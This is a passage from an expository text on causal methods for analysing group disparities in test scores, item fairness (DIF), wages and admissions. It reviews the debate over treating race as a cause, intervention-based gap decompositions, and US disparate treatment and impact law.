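James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the perception of race rather than race itself. An experimenter can change an employer's perception by changing the name on a résumé, and Gaebler and colleagues used the same idea to study prosecutors. This approach cannot measure how race affected a person's life before the decision. It is also of limited use for automated scoring, because an engine that receives only the text of an essay is not given the writer's identity.

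*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that researchers seldom specify what perceiving race includes. An employer who reads the name Jamal may also form beliefs about the applicant's family income. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who holds family income constant removes part of the effect under study. A researcher who treats them as separate is making a factual claim about how people think, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. They want researchers to state what they take race to be and what fair treatment would require, but they do not oppose experiments on discrimination.

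In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger describes such experiments as changing a signal of race rather than race itself. Whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. For example, a scoring engine might take points off for a grammatical construction common in African American English. One auditor might regard the construction as a signal of race, and another as an error that the scoring guide penalises.

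Other replies replace race with something narrower. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson argued in 2014 that causal questions about race should concern factors that someone could change, such as education or socioeconomic status. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components that researchers can study separately. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, present the idea as a way to study characteristics that seem immutable. A researcher can expose a decision-maker to a racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one component. For example, an exam board could teach the word "tricycle" to half of a group of English learners and compare the two halves. This would measure an effect of vocabulary. Adding up many such effects would not necessarily give an effect of race, because the components may reinforce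 one another.

A 2025 proposal uses causal abstraction to keep race itself as a cause. It treats race as a high-level summary of many lower-level features, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Changing a room's temperature always means changing how its molecules move, yet a rise in temperature can still cause ice to melt. This answers the claim that a socially constructed category cannot be a cause. But the analyst still has to specify which lower-level features make up race, and people who disagree about Jamal's counterpart would probably disagree about that too.

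Backtracking counterfactuals, which *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies to discrimination, are another way to avoid the modularity assumption. An ordinary counterfactual changes a student's group and leaves the past alone. A backtracking counterfactual also changes the earlier circumstances that would have had to be different for the student to belong to another group. In the worked example, a different family history would probably have brought more resources too, so the counterpart might score 0 instead of −0.5.

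Philosophers also disagree about how much the dispute matters. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that, under many constructionist theories, it makes sense to imagine a person's race being different, and that an estimated effect of race can be a starting point for finding the mechanisms behind a disparity. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, suggests that when nobody can change a property, causal claims about it are often unclear and need to be made more specific. The claim that "race affects essay scores" could mean that human scorers react to names, that an engine penalises a dialect, or that schools teach some children badly. Each would call for a different remedy, so a testing agency needs the more specific claim whichever view is right.

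### DIF as a causal effect

DIF is a statistical pattern, so researchers can find it without treating the group as a cause. But psychometricians have also wanted to know what produces it. Liu, Zumbo and colleagues proposed a causal approach in *Investigating Causal DIF via Propensity Score Methods* (2016), and Suk and Lyu proposed another in *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026).

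In that first paper, Suk and Lyu define causal DIF as a difference in how a question works between two hypothetical worlds, one in which everyone belongs to one group and one in which everyone belongs to the other. Let C(r) be 1 if a student would answer correctly as a member of group r, and let T be proficiency. If group membership does not affect proficiency, a question has causal DIF when

P(C(1) = 1 | T = t) ≠ P(C(0) = 1 | T = t)

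at some level of proficiency t. If membership does affect proficiency, only the direct path from group to answer counts as DIF, and the path through proficiency is permitted.

Confounders can make causal DIF differ from statistical DIF. Suppose students who reach a certain level of algebra have the following chances of answering the New York bicycle question correctly.

| | English learners | Other students |
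|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 70% |
| Share who are recent immigrants | 60% | 10% |
| Overall chance of a correct answer | 48% | 68% |

Statistical DIF at this level of algebra is 20 percentage points. But being an English learner lowers the chance of a correct answer by only 10 points, both among recent immigrants and among everyone else. The other 10 points arise because recent immigrants make up a larger share of English learners than of other students, and they do worse on the question whether or not they are English learners.

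This definition still relies on an intervention that assigns students to groups, so Holland's objection applies to it. Suk and Lyu side with Holland in their second paper, *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, and call it conceptually ambiguous to ask how a female student would have done if she had been male.

### Splitting group membership into components

The second paper borrows a method that James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed in 2010. Their example divides a cigarette into nicotine and everything else. Smokers normally get both together, but an experimenter could in principle supply each separately and measure its effect. If only the other ingredients raise blood pressure, the experiment can separate the part of a cigarette's effect on heart attacks that passes through blood pressure from the rest. Unlike natural direct and indirect effects, these effects do not depend on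 combining two situations that can never occur together.

Suk and Lyu divide group membership in the same way, into a component that affects the answer only by changing the skill being tested and a component that affects it for reasons unrelated to that skill. They define separable DIF as the effect of the second component among people of equal proficiency.

The simpler version assumes that group membership does not affect proficiency. Suk and Lyu apply it to the SAT basketball question, where the unrelated component is exposure to sports that boys traditionally played. An experimenter could give some students a short lesson on the rules of basketball and others an irrelevant lesson. If C(e) is the answer a student would give at exposure level e, the question has simple separable DIF when

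P(C(high) = 1 | T = t) ≠ P(C(low) = 1 | T = t)

at some level of algebra ability t.

To estimate this effect from ordinary exam results, Suk and Lyu assume that boys and girls are equally good at algebra, that nothing influences both sex and the answer, and that exposure to sport is the only other difference that matters. They also assume that every boy had high exposure and every girl had low exposure, which they think was probably true in the 1980s. On these assumptions, the entire raw gap of roughly 27% between boys and girls would be an average effect of exposure.

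That would be a large effect, but the assumptions are doubtful. Some girls played basketball in the 1980s and some boys did not. Even if boys and girls in general are equally good at algebra, those who choose to take the SAT may not be.

The bicycle question needs the general version because English learners may also have learned less algebra. Suk and Lyu divide English-learner status into vocabulary (v), which affects the answer directly, and the ability to follow lessons in English (l), which affects algebra. An experimenter could explain before the test that "bi-" means two and "tri-" means three, and could separately assign students to mathematics teachers who do or do not speak their first language. The question has general separable DIF when

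P(C(high, l) = 1 | T(l) = t) ≠ P(C(low, l) = 1 | T(l) = t),

where C(v, l) is the student's answer with vocabulary v and lesson comprehension l, and T(l) is the algebra ability the student would have with that level of comprehension.

In the exam records, English learners are low on both vocabulary and lesson comprehension, and other students are high on both, so nobody in the data has a large vocabulary but trouble following lessons. Suk and Lyu fill in this missing combination by assuming that lesson comprehension affects the answer only through algebra ability. A student with a large vocabulary and poor comprehension would then do as well on the question as an observed student with a large vocabulary, the same algebra ability and the same background.

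The effect at a given ability is an average across students' backgrounds. Each background counts in proportion to how common it is and to how many English learners with that background have the ability in question. Suppose half of all students are poor, and that 30% of poor English learners and 10% of other English learners have ability t. If low vocabulary costs poor students 20 percentage points and others 10, the average effect is

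(0.5 × 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 17.5 points.

The estimate depends on the following assumptions.

- **Confounders:** the data include everything that influences both English-learner status and the answer, or both algebra ability and the answer. Suk and Lyu name immigration status and socioeconomic status.
- **Overlap:** at every background, both groups include students at the ability in question.
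- **A fixed link:** each component always matches group membership, so every English learner has a limited vocabulary.
- **Separate paths:** vocabulary does not affect algebra ability, and lesson comprehension does not affect the answer in any other way.

The last assumption is easier to accept for the proposed experiment than for exam records. Spending a few minutes learning two prefixes would hardly change a student's skill in algebra. But exam records reflect years of schooling, during which a larger English vocabulary would probably help a student understand mathematics lessons, and following those lessons in English would teach the student more words.

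If exposure to sport always matches sex, the formula for the effect of exposure is the same as the formula for the effect of sex. The method changes only how the number is interpreted, and the data would look the same if girls knew the rules of basketball but felt that the question was not written for them. Suk and Lyu defend the fixed link between exposure and sex partly by appealing to the constructivist view that gender is a bundle of roles, expectations and experiences. On that view, exposure to sport is only one part of the bundle, so attributing the whole difference to it needs separate evidence, which a randomised lesson or rewording would provide.

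### Simulation and real data

Suk and Lyu tested their methods on simulated data. For the simple version they used causal forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies between people. For the general version they used Bayesian additive regression trees, which predict the answer by adding up the predictions of many small trees. The table shows how often each method reported separable DIF in 500 repetitions when the true proficiency was known.

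| Version and true effect | 1,000 test-takers | 2,000 test-takers | 4,000 test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no effect | 4.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Simple, constant effect | 46.8% | 79.4% | 97.4% |
| Simple, effect varies with proficiency | 62.2% | 91.2% | 99.8% |
| General, no effect | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| General, constant effect | 12.6% | 33.8% | 78.0% |
| General, effect varies with proficiency | 21.8% | 66.2% | 97.4% |

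Both methods rarely detected effects that did not exist, but the general one often missed real effects. The constant effect was 0.5 on the logit scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 62%. With 1,000 test-takers, the general method missed this effect 87% of the time, so a negative result from a sample of that size is weak evidence of no effect. Results were similar when Suk and Lyu estimated proficiency from 60 other questions but diverged more with 30, because the estimates contained more error. They generated the data so that the fixed link held, so we cannot tell from the simulation how the methods perform when it fails.

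Suk and Lyu also examined two word problems from a 12-question mathematics test taken by 2,200 adults in the United States. One was about a taxi fare per quarter mile and the other about books sold by the dozen. They counted anyone who scored at least half marks on a vocabulary test as proficient in English vocabulary, and adjusted for household income and college education. Their method detected separable DIF in both the taxi question (p = 0.003) and the books question (p = 0.012). The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression had also flagged both.

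The causal method therefore identified the same questions as the older methods. Suk and Lyu conclude that English vocabulary caused the differences and recommend revising both questions. Their explanation is plausible, since a person who doesn't know that a dozen is 12 cannot solve the books question. But they estimated mathematical ability from only the ten remaining questions, and noise in such estimates can create an apparent difference between groups whose true abilities differ. Suk and Lyu acknowledge that measurement error may affect the results. Running the same analysis on a question with numbers and no words would help test their explanation. If people with larger vocabularies also did better on that question at equal estimated ability, the cause would more likely be noise than wording.

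### What an auditor can still ask

The table shows a question that each position would allow an auditor of a scored test to ask.

| Position | Question |
|---|---|
| Holland | Does rewording a question help one group more than another? |
| Pearl | How would this student have scored in another group, according to a stated causal diagram? |
| Greiner and Rubin | Do scorers give an essay a different score when they believe its writer belongs to another group? |
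| VanderWeele and Robinson | How would scores change if schooling or family income changed? |
| Sen and Wasow, Suk and Lyu | Does one component of group membership, such as vocabulary, affect the answer? |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | Which differences between students should not affect their scores, given what membership of the group involves? |

If Holland is right, an auditor cannot report the total effect of −0.3 in the worked example as an effect of group membership, and counterfactual fairness has no meaning for race or sex. The parts of the −0.3 can still have other causes. An agency could replace the machine with one that made no deduction, which would raise each disadvantaged student's score by 0.1 points. If teachers' low expectations caused the other 0.2-point loss, changing how teachers treat those students would remove it. Statistical DIF also remains meaningful, because it compares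 existing students and does not depend on how anyone would have done in another group.

English-learner status is an intermediate case. Suk and Lyu treat it as something nobody can change, which is true of a child's first language. But a school decides whether to classify a child as an English learner, and could in principle assign borderline children at random. The effect of the classification is therefore well defined even by Holland's standard, although it differs from the effect of growing up with another language.

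The constructivist objection applies even to the 0.1-point deduction, because an auditor who calls it bias assumes that students with equal proficiency should receive equal scores. Few people would dispute this assumption for a test meant to measure proficiency. People may well disagree about the other 0.2 points, so an auditor who reports both figures has to explain why each counts as unfair.

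## Estimating how far an intervention would close a gap

A testing agency that wants to narrow a group gap needs to know how large the gap would be after a change that somebody could make, such as better teaching or a corrected scoring engine. An intervention-based decomposition divides the observed gap into the part that the change would remove and the part that would remain. The change does not alter anyone's group membership, so an analyst can make the estimate without treating race or sex as a cause or asking how students would have scored as members of another group.

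*Disparity Analysis* (Opacic 2024, joint work with Lai Wei and Xiang Zhou) calls estimating how far an intervention would close a gap the prescriptive approach, and contrasts it with descriptive approaches such as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Its example is the gap in college completion between Black and white students. A descriptive analysis divides the gap according to differences in family background, family structure, school performance and behaviour, and the selectivity of students' colleges. A prescriptive analysis estimates how much the gap would shrink if admissions policies changed which students, by race or economic background, attended more selective colleges.

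### Remaining gaps in the worked example

In the worked example, the group gap in scores is −0.8, of which −0.5 comes from background resources, −0.2 from lower proficiency at equal resources and −0.1 from the machine.

Equalising resources means giving members of the disadvantaged group resources drawn at random from the other group's distribution. Their resources then average 0, their proficiency averages −0.2 and their scores average −0.3. Equalising proficiency in the same way brings their average proficiency to 0 and their average score to −0.1. Correcting the machine removes its deduction but leaves everyone's proficiency unchanged, so the gap becomes −0.7.

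| Intervention | Gap that remains | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise resources | −0.3 | 63% |
| Equalise proficiency | −0.1 | 88% |
| Equalise proficiency only among students with the same resources | −0.6 | 25% |
| Correct the machine | −0.7 | 13% |

The shares do not add up to 100%, as expected, because the effects of the interventions overlap. Resources affect scores only through proficiency, so equalising proficiency also removes the 0.5 points that equalising resources would remove. Each row describes a separate policy, whereas the direct, indirect and spurious parts divide a single gap.

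### Childhood resources, test scores and wages

Fryer found that controlling for scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) removed most of the wage gap between Black and white men. Jackson and VanderWeele reanalysed the data to estimate how much of the gap would remain if Black men had the same distribution of test scores as white men but kept their own childhood circumstances.

The main sample for wages was 1,154 men from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, who were in their early forties when the survey recorded their pay in 2006 or 2007. The measures of childhood resources were the mother's education, household income and whether the family was poor. About 49% of the Black men and 10% of the white men grew up in poverty.

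Let Y be the logarithm of a man's hourly wage, R be 1 for a Black man and 0 for a white man, X be childhood resources, and S be the AFQT score. C stands for characteristics, such as age, that every comparison holds constant. The method uses three regressions:

Y = φ₀ + φ₁R + φ₂C + error

Y = γ₀ + γ₁R + γ₂X + γ₃C + error

Y = θ₀ + θ₁R + θ₂X + θ₃S + θ₄C + error

The observed wage gap was φ₁ = −0.41. The gap would be γ₁ = −0.30 if Black men had the same distribution of childhood resources as white men, and θ₁ = −0.11 if they had the same distribution of both resources and test scores. All three values are coefficients on R.

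Equalising test scores alone requires another step, because childhood resources would still differ and could affect wages in other ways, for example through family contacts. The remaining gap is therefore θ₁ plus θ₂ times the gap in resources. The first two regressions supply the gap in resources. Leaving X out of the second regression changes the coefficient on R from γ₁ to φ₁, and this change equals γ₂ times the gap in resources. The gap in resources is therefore (φ₁ − γ₁) / γ₂, which gives

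remaining gap = θ₁ + (θ₂ / γ₂)(φ₁ − γ₁).

The ratio θ₂ / γ₂ is the share of the effect of resources on wages that does not pass through test scores. If it were 0, equalising scores would achieve as much as equalising both scores and resources. In the worked example, where proficiency replaces the test score, the ratio is 0 and the formula gives −0.1. For wages, the remaining gap was −0.14, which implies that roughly a quarter of the effect of childhood resources did not pass through test scores.

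| What the intervention equalises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood resources | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Childhood resources and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood resources | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |

The last two percentages are almost the same but are shares of different gaps. The 65% is a share of the −0.30 gap between men with equal childhood resources. Under the same linear models, that intervention would shrink the full gap from −0.41 to −0.22, a reduction of only 46%. It would give Black men from poor families the scores of white men from poor families, which are also low. Equalising test scores alone would also remove the differences in scores that come from childhood poverty.

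Without adjustment for childhood resources, controlling for test scores reduced the gap by 69% in the same sample. Omitting the resources that Jackson and VanderWeele could measure had therefore inflated Fryer's result only slightly. But the estimate for equalising test scores alone is imprecise. The remaining gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to +0.06. The true reduction could be anywhere from less than a fifth of the gap to all of it.

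Childhood resources mattered more for health. Black men rated their physical health 0.14 standard deviations lower than white men did. Equalising resources alone would leave a gap of −0.04, and equalising test scores alone would leave −0.02, neither of which differs clearly from zero. Black men's odds of incarceration were 3.54 times those of white men. Equalising resources would reduce that ratio to 2.39, and equalising test scores would reduce it to 1.86.

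### The assumptions behind the wage estimates

The estimate for equalising childhood resources requires that, among men of the same race and age, nothing left out of the regression affects both childhood resources and wages. The estimate for equalising test scores requires that, among men of the same race, age and childhood resources, nothing left out affects both test scores and wages. The estimate for equalising both requires both assumptions.

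Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that some confounding probably remains. Their model leaves out parents' occupations, for example, and household income was missing for almost a fifth of the men. The regressions above also assume that an increase in childhood resources or test scores has the same effect for Black and white men. Jackson and VanderWeele doubt this for childhood resources.

Another problem arises if childhood resources affect a confounder of the test score. For example, richer families may get their children into better secondary schools, which may raise both test scores and later wages. Leaving school quality out of the regression would confound the estimated effect of test scores on wages. Adding it as an ordinary control would hold constant one of the ways childhood resources affect wages. Jackson and VanderWeele provide other formulas for this case, but these formulas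 still require data on school quality.

If the assumptions hold, part of an ordinary Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition has a causal interpretation. When the regression includes both childhood resources and test scores, the part of the gap it attributes to test scores is the amount by which equalising test scores would reduce the gap. The part it attributes to resources generally has no such interpretation, because the regression holds test scores constant. In the worked example, the regression attributes none of the gap to resources, although equalising them would reduce it by 0.5 points.

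### Years of education instead of test scores

Jackson and VanderWeele regard test scores as a stand-in for educational attainment, so they repeated the analysis with total years of education, the more obvious measure.

| Outcome | Reduction from equalising test scores alone | Reduction from equalising years of education alone |
|---|---|---|
| Log wages | 66% | 27% |
| Incarceration | 65% | 13% |
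| Health | 85% | 16% |

They suggest that the groups may have differed more in test scores than in schooling. Black men scored about one standard deviation lower than white men but had only 0.7 fewer years of education, about a third of a standard deviation. If that is right, years of education could matter a great deal to each person and still account for little of the gap.

Both analyses estimate how much the wage gap would shrink if Black and white men had equal educations, but the first estimate is two-thirds and the second is about a quarter. The first is the wrong figure to cite in support of keeping students in school longer.

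### Who receives a treatment and who benefits

A treatment such as a college education may help some people more than others, and groups may differ in whether it reaches those it would help most. Yu and Elwert developed a decomposition that separates these differences. For each group, let y be the average outcome if nobody received the treatment, p the share of people who receive it, and e its average effect. Let c be the covariance between receiving the treatment and its effect on the person, which is positive when those who would gain more are more likely to receive it. The group's average outcome is then y + pe + c. With a subscript of 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, the group gap is

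(y₁ − y₀) + (p₁ − p₀)e₁ + p₀(e₁ − e₀) + (c₁ − c₀).

The four terms are the differences between groups in baseline outcomes, how many people receive the treatment, its average effect, and selection into it. Yu and Elwert write that earlier methods had no selection term.

Tutoring can illustrate selection. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the students would gain 4 points from tutoring and the other half would gain nothing. Suppose also that half of each group receives tutoring. In the advantaged group, tutoring goes to exactly the students who would benefit, so the average rises by 2 points. In the disadvantaged group, schools assign tutoring at random, so the average rises by 1 point. Tutoring widens the gap by 1 point even though both groups receive it at the same rate and would benefit equally on average.

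Each term also corresponds to a step in an intervention. The first step reassigns the treatment at random within each group, which removes the selection term. The second gives the disadvantaged group the treatment at the advantaged group's rate. The third withdraws the treatment from everyone, which removes the effect term and leaves only the baseline difference. A policymaker can stop after any step. In the tutoring example, the first step would close the gap, but only by lowering the advantaged group's average by one point.

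Yu and Elwert applied the method to college graduation and family income, using data on 2,008 people from the same national survey who had finished high school. They compared people from families in the top 40% of incomes with people from families in the bottom 40%. In their late thirties and early forties, those from the lower-income families ranked an average of 21 percentiles lower in income.

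| Term | Share of the 21-percentile gap |
|---|---|
| Baseline outcomes | Nearly 90% |
| Rate of college graduation | About 15% |
| Average effect of a degree | Not significantly different from zero |
| Selection into college graduation | About −7% |

The graduation rates were 34% and 9%, but a degree raised a person's income rank by only 11 to 15 percentiles on average, depending on the group and the model. Multiplying that increase by the 25-point difference in rates gives about 3 percentiles, so most of the 21-percentile gap would remain even if both groups graduated at the same rate.

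The selection term is negative because people who stood to gain more from a degree were more likely to get one if they came from lower-income families, but less likely if they came from higher-income families. Yu and Elwert think poorer students may treat college more as an investment and richer students more as a social norm. The term was statistically significant in all three machine-learning versions of the analysis, but not in the version that used conventional regression models.

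All these estimates assume that the data include every common cause of graduation and later income. Yu and Elwert adjusted for many characteristics, including AFQT scores and whether people expected to go to college. An unmeasured confounder would have to be about three times as strong as those expectations, an especially strong confounder, to reduce the estimated contribution of graduation rates to zero.

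### Differences that an intervention leaves alone

Equalising graduation rates for everyone would mean that people from poorer families graduated as often as people from richer ones, despite lower high-school test scores. A policymaker may consider this impractical or undesirable, so Yu and Elwert also estimated the effect of equalising graduation rates only among people with the same AFQT score. The contribution of graduation rates fell from about 15% of the income gap to between 3% and 6%.

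In this second analysis, the AFQT score is an allowable covariate. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, argues that analysts should choose such covariates explicitly, because the choice expresses a judgement about equity. They have to choose separately for the gap in outcomes and for the intervention. For example, a researcher could measure the full income gap between groups but consider only interventions that preserve differences in graduation that are due to earlier test scores.

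An analyst estimating the effect of a degree on income has to adjust for confounders such as parents' education, which may affect both a person's chance of graduating and their later income. Adjusting for parents' education doesn't imply that a policy should preserve the lower graduation rate of people whose parents left school early. With Jackson's formulas, an analyst can adjust for a confounder without treating it as an acceptable reason for unequal treatment.

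### Lotteries and limited places

Jackson and VanderWeele's interventions assign people values drawn at random from another group's distribution. Yu and Elwert object that, for a treatment such as college, this combines two changes. It raises the rate in the disadvantaged group, but it also undoes any tendency for the treatment to reach the people who would benefit most. The group's average changes by

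(p₀ − p₁)e₁ − c₁.

Suppose both groups in the tutoring example receive tutoring at the same rate, but the disadvantaged group's tutoring now goes to the students who would gain from it. Assigning it at random would then lower that group's average by a point, even though the rates were already equal. This result would be accurate for a real lottery but a poor guide to a policy that added places and continued to choose students by need.

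Opacic distinguishes lottery-type interventions from affirmative-action-type ones for a similar purpose. A hypothetical example shows how much the details can matter. Two groups are the same size, and 30% of the college students in each are well prepared. Attending a selective college would raise a well-prepared student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points and anyone else's by 5. All the well-prepared students in the advantaged group and a third of those in the disadvantaged group attend one, and nobody else does. The table shows how many percentage points selective colleges add to each group's graduation rate under different policies.

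| Policy | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present admissions | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Extra places for the other well-prepared students | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Present number of places, divided equally among well-prepared students from each group | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Present number of places, assigned by a lottery among all students | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

All three alternatives close the difference that selective colleges create. But the lottery does so by lowering the graduation rate in both groups, because it gives many places to students who gain little from them. An estimate of the remaining gap should therefore include each group's expected average.

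### Interventions on a few people or on everyone

The effect of a treatment may also depend on how many people receive it. In 2018 about 35% of Americans aged 25 or older had a bachelor's degree. If everyone had one, having a degree would no longer distinguish one job applicant from another, and its effect on pay would probably change. Data from the current labour market cannot show by how much.

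In *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, Lundberg (2024) defines this estimand as the gap that would remain, on average, in a sample of people from each group if researchers could reassign the treatment for that sample. Reassigning it for a small sample would leave the labour market much as it is, so the result can inform a pilot programme, though not necessarily a national one.

Lundberg compared Americans whose fathers held professional jobs with those whose fathers held working-class jobs. The first group's log income was 0.32 higher on average, and 24% of its members had professional jobs themselves, compared with 8% of the second group. Lundberg estimated that most of the income gap would remain without this difference in occupations. If everyone in a sample had a professional job, 0.27 of the 0.32 would remain. The gap would also be nearly as large if everyone had a working-class job or if jobs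 were assigned at random.

The estimate adjusts for only a few characteristics, such as education, age and race, and Lundberg presents it mainly as an illustration. People from working-class families who reach professional jobs may have unusual ability or drive, in which case the estimate overstates how much of the gap the intervention would close, and the true remaining gap would be larger than 0.27.

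When an intervention gives everyone the same value of a treatment, the remaining gap can depend on that value. Suppose the machine in the worked example gave members of the disadvantaged group 1.2 points for each point of proficiency, minus its usual 0.1, and gave everyone else a score equal to their proficiency. The remaining gap would be −0.1 if every student had a proficiency of 0, and +0.1 if every student had a proficiency of 1.

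### Whether anyone can reassign a score

Institutions can change some targets directly. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026), for example, applies these methods to racial disparities in uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the target is whether doctors intensify a patient's treatment. A health system can instruct its doctors to do that, but nobody can similarly give a student a higher test score and expect the student's later life to change accordingly.

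The main objection to Jackson and VanderWeele's estimate that equalising test scores would close 66% of the wage gap is that employers presumably pay for skills, not for AFQT scores, which they seldom see. The estimate therefore applies only to interventions that raise scores by raising the underlying skills. Closing a test-score gap of about one standard deviation removed 0.27 from the gap in log wages. If a coaching programme closed the same test-score gap, but only a quarter of the gain came from better skills and the rest from test technique, it would remove about 0.07 and leave a log-wage gap of −0.34.

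Coaching could also make the test less informative. In the worked example, if coaching in test technique raised every score in the disadvantaged group by 0.8 points, the score gap would disappear but the proficiency gap would remain. A college that used the scores to predict coursework performance would then overestimate how well the coached students would do.

Jackson and VanderWeele say that the nature of the educational intervention is critical and suggest policies that might raise skills, such as making school funding less dependent on local property taxes. But their method does not estimate how those policies would affect test scores, which requires separate evidence. If a funding reform closed a fifth of the test-score gap through better teaching, a rough estimate of the remaining wage gap would be −0.41 + 0.27 / 5, or about −0.36. Even this estimate assumes that employers would value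 skills gained through the reform as much as the skills that already distinguish high scorers from low scorers.

The objection is weaker when the outcome is a decision based on the score, because a higher score can then change the decision, whatever produced the score. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026) studied such a decision at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers there give each grant proposal a preliminary score, and panels then discuss about half of the proposals, mainly those with the best scores. In data from 2014 to 2016, panels discussed 56.4% of proposals by white researchers and 43.9% of those by Black researchers. The estimated gap was 12.3 percentage points.

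Equalising the preliminary scores would leave a gap of only 0.1 points, with a 95% credible interval from −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising the researchers' career stage, degrees and institutional funding would change the gap very little, as would equalising the type of application or the field of review. Prakash and colleagues conclude that anyone trying to reduce the gap should look for practical ways to remove the racial disparity in scores.

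The result shows where the disparity arises, but not why. Panels relied heavily on the scores, so equalising the scores was always likely to remove most of the gap, although panels could make exceptions. The same result could arise if reviewers scored Black researchers' proposals unfairly, if those researchers had less support in preparing them, or both. Prakash and colleagues also warn that the estimate may be wrong if the data omitted some aspect of a proposal's quality that affected both its score and the panel's decision.

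In January 2025, the agency changed how reviewers assess the researcher and the institution. Reviewers used to rate each separately on a nine-point scale, but now record only whether the expertise and resources are appropriate. The reform was meant partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues also simulated part of it by converting old ratings to two categories. With cut-offs that reflected past rates of discussion, the change was unlikely to alter the racial gap substantially. The simulation depends on assumptions about how reviewers combine their ratings, but it models a change that the agency can make, unlike equalising scores.

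A panel can discuss only a limited number of proposals, so raising one proposal's score can push another out of discussion. Suppose a panel discusses 44 of 100 proposals from Black researchers and 168 of 300 from white researchers. If it still discussed 212 proposals but at equal rates for both groups, the rate for Black researchers would rise from 44% to 53% and the rate for white researchers would fall from 56% to 53%. Prakash and colleagues allow for this by keeping each panel's overall discussion rate fixed.

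Randomised experiments on real programmes avoid the need to reassign scores, but the options they test may be too weak to close a gap. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) reanalyses 30 experiments in which students received one of two conditions. Completion rates were about 18 percentage points higher for students with high prior achievement than for those with low. Choosing the better condition for each group produced no detectable narrowing of the gap overall, and the data were compatible with changes from about −1.5 to +0.7 points. Choosing the combination with the smallest gap in the observed results narrowed it by only 3.6 points on average, partly by giving high achievers the worse condition. The experiments compared only existing conditions, so they could not test whether extra help for low achievers would do more.

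## Matching the measure to legal and policy questions

A testing agency, a court and a legislature may all ask whether a test is biased, but they usually want to know different things. The table lists five common questions and the measure to use for each.

| Question | Measure | Data | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scoring engine accurate for every group? | Gap in machine scores at equal proficiency | Responses with two independent human scores, and other evidence of proficiency | The human scorers are fair |
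| Did the decision-maker treat equals differently? | Gap in decisions among people with the same file | Everything the decision-maker saw | The records omit nothing that affected decisions and differs between groups |
| Does a rule exclude a group without adequate justification? | Gap in selection rates, and how well the rule predicts performance | Decisions and later performance, under this rule and its alternatives | The record of performance is unbiased |
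| Where did the gap arise? | Direct, indirect and spurious parts | Background, mediators and scores | The causal diagram is correct |
| What would equalise outcomes? | Gap that remains after a stated intervention | Evidence of what the intervention changes | The effect stays the same when the intervention reaches everyone |

If the college in the worked example sets each applicant's priority equal to the machine's score, the gaps for the first three questions are −0.1, 0 and −0.8 points. The college and its critics could therefore truthfully report different gaps, 0 and −0.8 points respectively.

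The question about the engine is the easiest to investigate, because the agency controls the engine and can pay people to rescore a random sample of essays. If the difference between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of half a point, an audit needs about 1,600 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 points.

### Equal treatment by the decision-maker

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids it in employment. Title VI forbids it on grounds of race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most colleges. An analyst looking for it in admissions officers' decisions compares applicants with equal scores, even if the scores are biased.

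By that comparison, adding 0.1 points for members of the disadvantaged group to cancel the engine's error can itself be disparate treatment. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, a college generally cannot give applicants extra points for their race, so correcting the engine would be safer.

Correcting bias raises a further legal question. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe training methods that use group membership to choose between models but not to score individuals. Some scholars think these methods avoid the legal problem, but few developers have adopted them.

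### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is the greater harm that an apparently neutral practice does to one group. The Supreme Court recognised it under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A disparate impact case has three steps, and each needs different evidence.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The main evidence is a comparison of selection rates.
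2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example with evidence that test scores predict performance. (In causal terms, this defence permits certain paths from group to outcome.)
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. This requires both selection rates and predictive accuracy for the alternative.

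The first step requires more than a gap in the workforce. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery based their claim on the high share of nonwhite workers in cannery jobs and the low share in other jobs. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the workers had to identify the hiring practice responsible for the gap.

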